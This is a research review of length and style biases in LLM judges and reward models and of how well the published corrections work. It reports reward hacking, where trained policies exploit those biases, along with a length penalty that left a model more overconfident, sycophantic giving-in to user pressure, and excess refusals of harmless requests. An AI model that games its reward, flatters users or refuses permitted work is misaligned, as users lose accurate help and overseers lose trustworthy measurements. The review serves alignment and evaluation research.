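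Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. To check whether people share the judges' preference for markdown, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Two readers are a weak standard, especially since they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The preference also depended on the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 picked markdown on every mathematics pair but had no overall preference in creative writing, so part of its preference for markdown may reflect a real advantage of structure in technical answers.

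With only 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score is up to 0.14, so Claude's −0.12 is consistent with no preference. The 0.56 gap between Claude and Llama is much harder to attribute to chance. All five judges could recognize a more complete answer. When Soumik cut good answers to about 40% of their length, each judge chose the full version in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs.

One length coefficient therefore cannot work for all judges. A deduction large enough to cancel Llama's preference for padding would penalize long answers under Claude, which gave padding no extra credit. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard partly avoid this problem because they fit the coefficient to the verdicts of whichever judge they use. The problem remains when a tester applies OpenAI's HealthBench slope to a different judge's scores.

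However, refitting doesn't prevent overcorrection. Even though Claude doesn't reward padding, a regression on its verdicts could produce a positive length coefficient because long answers are often more complete.

### Debiasing by prompt

Soumik compared nine ways of running each judge, including a basic prompt, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders. With the combined prompt, the judge gives rubric scores and reasoning for each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

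In a regression analysis, five of the 20 main comparisons with the basic prompt showed significant gains in agreement with people. With 20 comparisons, some can look significant by chance, so Soumik applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold. Three gains remained significant: the combined prompt for Claude (11.5 percentage points) and Gemini Flash (7.5), and step-by-step reasoning for Claude (7.3). Under McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one method was right and the other wrong, only the combined-prompt gains for Claude and Flash remained significant. Smaller gains for Llama with the combined prompt (4.5) and Flash with order swapping (4.7) did not remain significant in either analysis.

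Length bias did not fall as agreement rose. The combined prompt moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, including the three whose agreement rose most. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 but raised its length score from −0.12 to +0.06. The samples are small, but the pattern resembles a bias shifting from one feature to another. As with the Arena, agreement may have risen partly because the judges favour longer answers, as the voters do.

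*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods on newer judges. One warns the judge about a bias in advance, and the other asks it to critique its first verdict and decide again. Self-critique improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. On a test of length bias, it raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 26B from 76.4% to 91.6%, while a warning lowered it to 75.4%. Warnings worked better against fabricated citations, raising Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, compared with 84.4% for self-critique.

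In the formatting and citation tests, the wrong answer was always decorated and the right answer was always plain, so a judge that rejected every decorated answer would score 100%. The tests can therefore show that a judge no longer favors decoration, but not whether it has started to penalize it.

### Changing style and substance separately

Researchers have to edit the substance as well as the style to detect overcorrection. Ji, Li and colleagues did this in *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) with SciStyleBench, a test of how judges score scientific ideas. They took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, such as by making it grander or more confident. Others removed the supporting substance, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail, and some presented weak content in persuasive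 language.

Six judges scored the ideas with no background literature, with papers from the same field, and with papers retrieved for each idea. Style sensitivity is the average absolute difference in score between a restyled version and a plain paraphrase. Substance recognition is the share of pairs in which the version with better content scores higher. The last column below gives the share of pairs in which a plainly written sound idea outscores a weak one written persuasively. The figures are averages over the four general-purpose judges and all three settings.

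| Method | Style sensitivity | Substance recognition | Sound idea beats hyped one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Style report from a strong LLM | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style report from a trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The style reports describe how an idea is written and list what the judge should discount. When a strong LLM wrote the reports, hype swayed the judges much less, but their scores for sound ideas also moved more when the style changed. In the clearest case, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the sound idea to the hyped one every time, but its substance recognition fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Ji and colleagues call this overcorrection.

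A judge can also appear unbiased because it hardly distinguishes between ideas. OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned to review papers, had a style sensitivity of only 0.078 when it received papers from the same field, but its substance recognition in that setting was zero.

The trained extractor did best overall, but it learned from style labels that follow the benchmark's scheme, so it may do worse on unfamiliar styles. Some of the remaining sensitivity to style may also be justified. Human reviewers found that 92.5% of the restyled ideas they checked kept their substance, but only 87.5% of the most heavily hyped ones did. Clarity scores changed the most, and a grand narrative can make an idea less clear.

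Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran a similar test on scientific claims, with human annotators deciding which edits mattered. Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of surface edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of edits that made a claim broader or stronger. The paper also describes how RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, overcorrected for length by requiring correct answers to be no longer than incorrect ones. The shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a model could beat chance just by preferring short answers.

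### Informative answers that are wrong

Judges may favour long answers because they seem more informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it appears on a bench. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, said the name was not visible.

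The researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image or considering accuracy. They measured each judge's informativeness bias as the gap between its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one. To test whether length explained the bias, they had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the two lengths differed by at most five words.

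| Judge | Accuracy, more informative answer better | Accuracy, less informative answer better | Gap | Gap at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 40.2 |

Across four judges and two benchmarks, 61% to 83% of the gap remained at equal length. This may be an overestimate because repetition makes the padded answer worse, and the padded answer is usually the less informative one, so judges had other reasons to reject it. Judges are also usually instructed to look for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so they were partly following instructions.

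Still, length seems to be largely a proxy for informativeness, as Hu and colleagues also concluded. A length correction then leaves the judge's preference for informativeness intact. It subtracts the same amount from the scores of two equally long answers, so the one with confident false details keeps its advantage over the one that admits what the image doesn't show.

Two remedies show that reducing length bias does not guarantee better judging. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference, its length bias (the same kind of accuracy gap, measured for longer and shorter answers) fell from 32.9 to 16.9 points. Its overall accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 65.1%, because it rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. In Zou and colleagues' method, the judge corrects both candidate answers against the image and merges them into the reference. Length bias fell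 less, to 20.3 points, but accuracy rose to 75.8%.

These judges made little use of the images, since removing the image lowered their accuracy on the main benchmark by less than 3 percentage points. A judge that reads only text may check facts more carefully, so its bias may differ in size.

### Bias in a judge's internal activations

Some edits change a score while adding almost no length. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied seven kinds of cue to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a note saying the answer had been carefully revised raised the score by about 0.8 points on average. Adding a few explanatory phrases raised it by less than 0.2. A note saying most reviewers disliked the answer lowered it by 1.56.

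Unfavourable cues generally affected scores more than favourable ones did. They lowered average scores by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, with the other judges in between.

Xu and colleagues then examined the activations of three open models, which are the long lists of numbers that represent the input at each layer. They compared the activations for an original answer and its edited version, and looked for a consistent direction of change for each type of cue. Adding that direction to the activations for an unedited answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the activations for an edited answer brought the score back close to the original. A random direction of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

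They also tried replacing the direction for one bias with the direction for another. The replacement's effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than that of the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than that of a random one. The biases seem to share some internal mechanisms without being a single preference, which suggests that cancelling one would leave much of the others in place. The steering experiments covered only three kinds of unfavourable cue, and the researchers do not claim that judges normally produce biased scores through these directions alone.

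The directions could also help flag unreliable verdicts. A simple predictor based on them reached an AUC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for detecting when a cue would lower the score, on three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. The method requires access to the judge's activations, which developers of commercial models rarely provide.

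### Judge scores and measured ability

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that a judge prefers also do better on tests with known answers. They first had the Arena-Hard judge rate each answer for correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, as well as overall. Across models, the correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. These correlations don't show that style caused the verdicts, because a judge that likes an answer for other reasons may also rate its style highly.

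Edits provide better evidence. The researchers altered all the answers from their top-scoring model in one way at a time and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Edit | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A length correction might restore some of the 63%, but neither it nor a style correction that counts headings, lists and bold text would make the judge penalize errors more heavily. The correct and incorrect versions of an answer have nearly the same length and formatting, so either correction adjusts both scores by the same amount and leaves the small penalty for the error unchanged.

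For the comparison with measured ability, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 test items. They scored three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B before and after further training with DPO:

| Starting model | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 to 12.4 | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 |
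| Magpie | 18.0 to 40.8 | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 to 13.8 | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 |

The judge's score rose in every case while world knowledge fell. According to the abstract, judge preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since safety rose a little in two cases and by 5 points in the third. SOS-Bench also leaves out some qualities that make an answer useful, such as clear explanation.

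Feuer and colleagues did not test a style-corrected score, which might have risen less if the training mainly made answers longer and added formatting. But even a correction that removed the whole gain would not have revealed the loss of knowledge. Detecting that loss required questions with known answers, because the regression uses only the judge's verdicts and the measured style features.

The judges in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones are much better at catching clear errors. In the formatting test by Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct plain answer over the incorrect formatted one 97.6% of the time, even without a warning. The 2026 results on scientific claims suggest that judges still miss subtler changes in meaning.

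## Length corrections to reward models, tested under optimization

AlpacaEval's regression cannot directly correct the rewards of individual answers, which best-of-N and reinforcement learning rely on. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* that the regression requires the identity of the model that wrote each answer and the instruction that prompted it, which are not generally available when scoring answers for training.

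A reward model is typically a language model with an added layer that turns its final activations into one number, the reward. Researchers have corrected such models for length by adjusting the reward after the model computes it, editing the activations, or changing the training.

### Calibrating the finished rewards

Huang and colleagues treat a reward as the sum of a length-free reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they take a large collection of scored answers and use local regression. For each length, they fit a straight line to the rewards of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight. This gives the typical reward at each length, and the corrected reward is

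reward − typical reward at that length

Suppose answers of 1,500 characters typically get a reward of 5, and answers of 500 characters a reward of 2. A 1,500-character answer with a reward of 6 then has a corrected reward of 1. A 500-character answer with a reward of 4 has a corrected reward of 2, so it now ranks higher.

The method needs no retraining, and calibrating 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one processor. It assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, so answers that are longer because they include a needed step would lose reward they deserved.

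On RewardBench, calibration combined with a fixed length penalty raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. Calibration alone cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. Calibration also helped rank finished models. One calibrated reward model's ranking of AlpacaEval's models had a correlation of 0.975 with the early 2024 Arena ranking, close to the 0.98 of the length-controlled (LC) win rate.

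Huang and colleagues then used the rewards to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and trained models on the pairs with DPO. Calibrating the rewards raised the LC win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. DPO lowered the models' average score on eight standard benchmarks, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3, and calibration recovered part of the loss. The benchmark scores are useful separate evidence because the LC win rate itself adjusts for length.

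A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character was less reliable. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be large for one and negligible for another. When the researchers used reward models to rank AlpacaEval's entrants, the penalty had no effect on one reward model's ranking and made another's worse.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model's internal activations. They collect short and long correct solutions to the same problems, average the final-layer activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents verbosity. For a new answer with activations h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

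corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The reward layer then computes the reward from the corrected activations. This kind of linear probe works without a formula for how reward depends on length but requires access to the model's activations.

The probe was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, before and after the length correction.

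| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% to 45.8% | 83.7% to 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% to 75.3% | 67.7% to 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% to 84.5% | 71.0% to 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% to 78.9% | 67.5% to 75.9% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, seemed to recognize correct solutions when they were verbose but did no better than chance when they were concise. It was rewarding length, and the correction removed its apparent skill on verbose solutions.

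The four newer models had the opposite problem. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models often chose a wrong solution over a correct but wordy one. Some dislike of the expanded solutions may be reasonable, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them after being told to be "much more verbose", but wordiness is a poor reason to prefer a wrong answer. The probe closed most of the gap for three of the four models and little of it for Skywork-Llama-8B.

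Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique did not work for sycophancy, because it could not reliably reduce a reward model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing its agreement with their right ones. If a length correction shifts optimization towards flattery, that bias may therefore be harder to remove than the length bias.

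### Correcting length during training

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, build the correction into the reward model's training. They first train an ordinary reward model, which has the length bias. Then they train a small network to predict its rewards from length alone, which gives a curve of the bias. They continue training the reward model on human preferences while penalizing any correlation between its rewards and the curve. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, so the curve is updated as the bias changes.

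The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped slightly. A constant deduction per token would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

An older method, ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the developer discards the length output before using the model. Zhao and colleagues compared both methods with a fixed penalty, using each reward model for best-of-8 selection and for labelling DPO training pairs. These are LC win rates against the policy's answers before selection or DPO:

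| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma 2 9B | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3 | 62.9 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 69.2 | 62.7 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| ODIN | 71.4 | 63.5 | 58.9 | 58.0 |
| Fitted curve | 72.6 | 66.7 | 62.2 | 59.5 |

With the fitted curve, the Qwen policy's answers after DPO averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. Its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval rose from 17.4 to 19.0. The paper gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise.

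The correction also raised the Qwen reward model's accuracy from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, and lowered it from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they had preferred the longer one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on those pairs. They also acknowledge that people often have good reasons to prefer a detailed answer, so part of the fall may be overcorrection.

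*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews other evidence that this can happen. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that giving a reward model separate outputs for length and quality, or balancing its training data for length, more than doubled its errors on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Their method keeps the length output but varies its weight by prompt. When policies were trained with PPO, GPT-4o preferred the one trained on this method's rewards in 37% of comparisons and the one trained on uncorrected rewards in 28%, although the first policy's answers were shorter.

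ODIN's developers found that, at the same answer length, it produced better policies than an uncorrected reward model. Two later groups found no advantage, but one of them compared policies whose answers differed in length. The other group's ODIN policy performed worse after training than before, so that run may have failed.

### A length penalty that produced an overconfident model

Most of these studies checked whether answers became shorter and whether a judge liked them. Lamparth and colleagues also measured other features of the policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, minus a fixed penalty:

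reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The researchers used length-penalty weights (λ) of 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds each, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs 4 more points from the reward model to get the same score after the penalty.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and on TriviaQA, which has factual questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, each policy stated its best answer and the probability that the answer was correct. The AUROC of these stated probabilities is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher probability than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing which answer is correct.

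| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at λ = 8 the policy answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, stated higher confidence, and was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. All three changes were statistically significant, and a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have missed them.

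The same training without the penalty (λ = 0) left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged. This shows that the penalty caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning or the reward model alone.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution, with optimization pressure moving from length to expressed confidence. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the penalty mainly damaged the model's ability to answer factual questions. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 at λ = 0 and by 0.43 at λ = 8, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by only 0.04.

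With a penalty of λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were small and mostly within the margin of error. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, so there was little verbosity to correct, although a 256-token cap on training answers left limited room for growth. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an excessive penalty can cause harm that length and MMLU scores do not reveal, but weaker evidence about a penalty that merely cancels a bias.

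The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and trained only a small set of added weights. The runs varied considerably, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8. The researchers chose the penalty in advance rather than estimating it from the reward model's bias, so the result may not apply to calibration, the probe or the fitted curve.

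### Why a length penalty might raise confidence

Lamparth and colleagues propose that the policy stopped hedging. Models sometimes write more when they are unsure, adding qualifications and alternatives. The reward model already gave this extra text lower scores, and a length penalty lowers them further.

Fein and colleagues had measured the reward models' penalty for hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers and comparing the rewards. Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the GRPO experiment, the drop was 27.1 points. On nearly every MMLU question, it also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it.

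This could explain why the penalty mattered. Without it, a policy can keep a hedge if the longer answer earns enough reward in other ways. The penalty adds an incentive to drop the hedge, because doing so shortens the answer as well as raising the reward model's score.

The researchers did not count hedges or test whether confidence affected rewards more in the penalized policies' answers. They suggest checking whether more confident answers score higher than equally long answers to the same prompt. Lost hedges would also not explain why the policy gave more wrong answers.

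According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) used the same form of penalty in PPO training with three larger models. GPT-4's preference for the penalized policy still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policy refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare refusal rates with an unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused it.

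### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty might also encourage flattery, if flattering answers tend to be shorter. To find out, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault, and an LLM judge had labelled whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour.

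After adjustment for differences between models and between posts, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), which may be because criticism takes more explaining. When the researchers instead used the models' yes-or-no verdicts on a separate question, they found no reliable link between these verdicts and the length of the full answers.

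A penalty on every character would favour the endorsing answers if rewards were otherwise equal. But sycophancy did not clearly increase in the GRPO experiment. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy abandoned it 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. This test measures giving in to pressure rather than endorsing bad behaviour, and the rate was already 65% before training.

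### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A reward model can show no correlation between score and length when answers to all prompts are pooled, yet still favour longer or shorter answers to each prompt. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within each prompt.

The correlation between length and reward across all prompts can differ from the correlation within each prompt because rewards for different prompts do not share a common scale. A reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to every reward for one prompt would fit the training data equally well. If some prompts happen to have both longer answers and higher rewards, the pooled correlation is positive even if length hardly matters within each prompt.

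In this constructed example, a calibration method fits one straight line to all six answers:

| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 | 11 |
| A | 200 | 4 | 8 |
| A | 300 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| B | 400 | 16 | 12 |
| B | 500 | 17 | 9 |

The line rises by 4 points per 100 tokens, mostly because prompt B has longer answers and higher rewards. Subtracting 4 points for every 100 tokens above the average length of 300, and adding 4 for every 100 below it, makes the pooled correlation between length and reward exactly zero. But within each prompt, the original reward rises by only 1 point per 100 tokens, so the corrected reward falls by 3, and best-of-3 selection picks the shortest answer instead of the longest.

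### The best-of-N retest

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this happens with real reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K problems. Each of five reward models then selected the best answer to every prompt and problem with no correction, with Huang and colleagues' calibration, and with the linear probe. The researchers had fitted both corrections on separate prompts.

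On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average absolute within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The length-controlled (LC) win rates below compare the answers picked with a correction against those picked without one, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With calibration | With probe | LC win rate, calibration | LC win rate, probe |
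|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

For all three Skywork models, calibration turned a mild preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones, as in the constructed example. It changed win rates only slightly, with two significant gains, two significant losses and one result near 50%.

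On GSM8K, all five reward models favoured longer solutions after calibration. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the within-prompt correlation between reward and length rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the accuracy of the selected solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for the other four models. One possible cause is that harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower rewards, in which case a fit pooled across problems would add reward to long solutions.

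The probe did better, bringing the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and raising the LC win rate for four of them. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose win rate fell further with the probe than with calibration. Its uncorrected version had slightly favoured short answers, and the LC win rate still responds somewhat to length, so the loss may partly reflect a change in the length of the selected answers. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

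The probe had an advantage in this comparison because its direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, while the calibration curve came from all prompts together. A calibration fitted within prompts might also have done better, but the retest did not include one. The retest also used the default calibration strength, although Huang and colleagues had found that a somewhat higher setting worked best on RewardBench. Three of the probe's five developers also worked on the retest, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

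On RewardBench 2, a probe built from GSM8K solutions raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's pooled correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, so a pooled check could have made the probe look harmful. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as undoing part of the model's dislike of long answers.

Best-of-64 selection does not change the policy, so these results cannot show what a model would learn from the corrected rewards. In Huang and colleagues' own DPO experiments, policies trained on calibrated rewards did better than those trained on uncalibrated ones. Those experiments used different reward models, which had a strong length bias.

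### What thirty published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and preference training, most of them concerned with length. They checked whether each work measured both the quality of the resulting policy's answers and any shift towards other unwanted features. None measured enough to rule out bias substitution. They also prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot rule it out.

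Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. The evidence for two of these, calibration and the linear probe, comes from the retest. In another, Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO. At one training setting, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. Changes at other settings were within the margin of error.

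Twelve more works reported better answers after the correction but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on answer quality. These gaps do not mean that the methods failed, and the twelve reported improvements may well be real.

None of the 30 papers measured the policy's expressed confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. A 2026 paper by Srivastava and colleagues, whose method targets several superficial features at once, was one of the few to check another side effect. Under best-of-N selection, the method raised the rate of refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points compared with the uncorrected reward model.

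## A critic's score debiased to different strengths and used as the reward

Most studies of corrected reward models use another judge to evaluate the resulting policy, and that judge may also have a length bias. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on math problems, using as the reward a biased score corrected for length at four different strengths. A program can check the final answers to such problems against known solutions, so the researchers could see whether a change in the score came with a change in accuracy.

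### What the critic predicts

The score comes from a critic, the value model that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. Here the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the critic learns to estimate, at any point in a solution, the probability that the final answer will be correct. Developers normally discard the critic after training. Li and colleagues froze theirs and used its estimate at the end of each solution as the reward for further training.

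Unlike an LLM judge, a critic receives no grading instructions and outputs only a number. It also learns from checked outcomes rather than human preferences, so its length bias cannot come from people preferring long answers.

Li and colleagues trained the critic on 563,200 checked solutions written by a version of Qwen3-4B. The critic's AUC for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones was 0.96, partly because its scores reflected how hard each problem was. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.58 for assuming that shorter solutions are correct.

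### Separating the bias from real signal

LLM judges usually favour long answers, but this critic favoured short ones. Across 16,384 solutions, its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for those that reached the 5,120-token limit. Much of the decline reflected real errors, since accuracy fell from 92% to 14%.

Other work confirms that length carries information about correctness. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 solutions per problem and found that longer ones were typically less likely to be correct, mainly because the model had made an early mistake and rarely recovered. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), picking the shortest of several reasoning chains instead of a random one raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points.

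Li and colleagues isolated the bias by comparing solutions to the same problem that had the same outcome. Longer solutions still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43, although length doesn't make a correct solution any less correct.

Even a good predictor would show some of this pattern. When a critic cannot determine whether a solution is correct, length is useful evidence, and relying on it lowers the scores of long solutions that happen to be correct. Li and colleagues call such a bias "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against." It becomes a problem when the score is used as a reward, because a policy can change the length of a solution without changing whether it is correct.

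Their correction is stratified, but unlike the length-balanced win rate it groups answers by outcome as well as by length. They took 512 solutions from the starting policy, of which 53.5% were correct, and sorted them into ten groups by length. In each group, they calculated how far the correct solutions' average score was from the average for all correct solutions, and did the same for the incorrect ones. The mean of the two differences is the group's offset, and the corrected score is

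critic's score − offset for that length

A hypothetical example shows why the outcomes have to be kept separate. Suppose 80 of 100 short solutions and 20 of 100 long ones are correct, and the critic gives them the raw scores below.

| Solution | Raw score | Offsets within outcomes | Pooled offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Long, correct | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Short, incorrect | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
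| Long, incorrect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The critic's score is biased by 0.10 points in favour of short solutions. Offsets estimated within each outcome are +0.05 for short solutions and −0.05 for long ones, and subtracting them removes the bias exactly. If the analyst pools the outcomes, short solutions average 0.78 and long ones 0.32, so the offsets become +0.23 and −0.23. Subtracting these makes long solutions score 0.36 points more than short ones with the same outcome.

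The pooled correction wrongly treats the lower accuracy of long solutions as part of the bias. Even a perfect score, 1 for every correct solution and 0 for every wrong one, would fall with length in the pooled data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show more generally that removing a feature's influence overall and removing it within outcome classes are different requirements. The right one depends on what caused the correlation, and enforcing the wrong one can discard real information. Even when the right requirement is met, lengthening an individual answer may still change its score.

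Li and colleagues' correction lowered the critic's AUC from 0.959 to 0.941, so it removed a little useful information. It also left some dependence on length. Among correct solutions, the correlation between score and length weakened from −0.58 to −0.26, and among incorrect ones it reversed, from −0.32 to +0.22.

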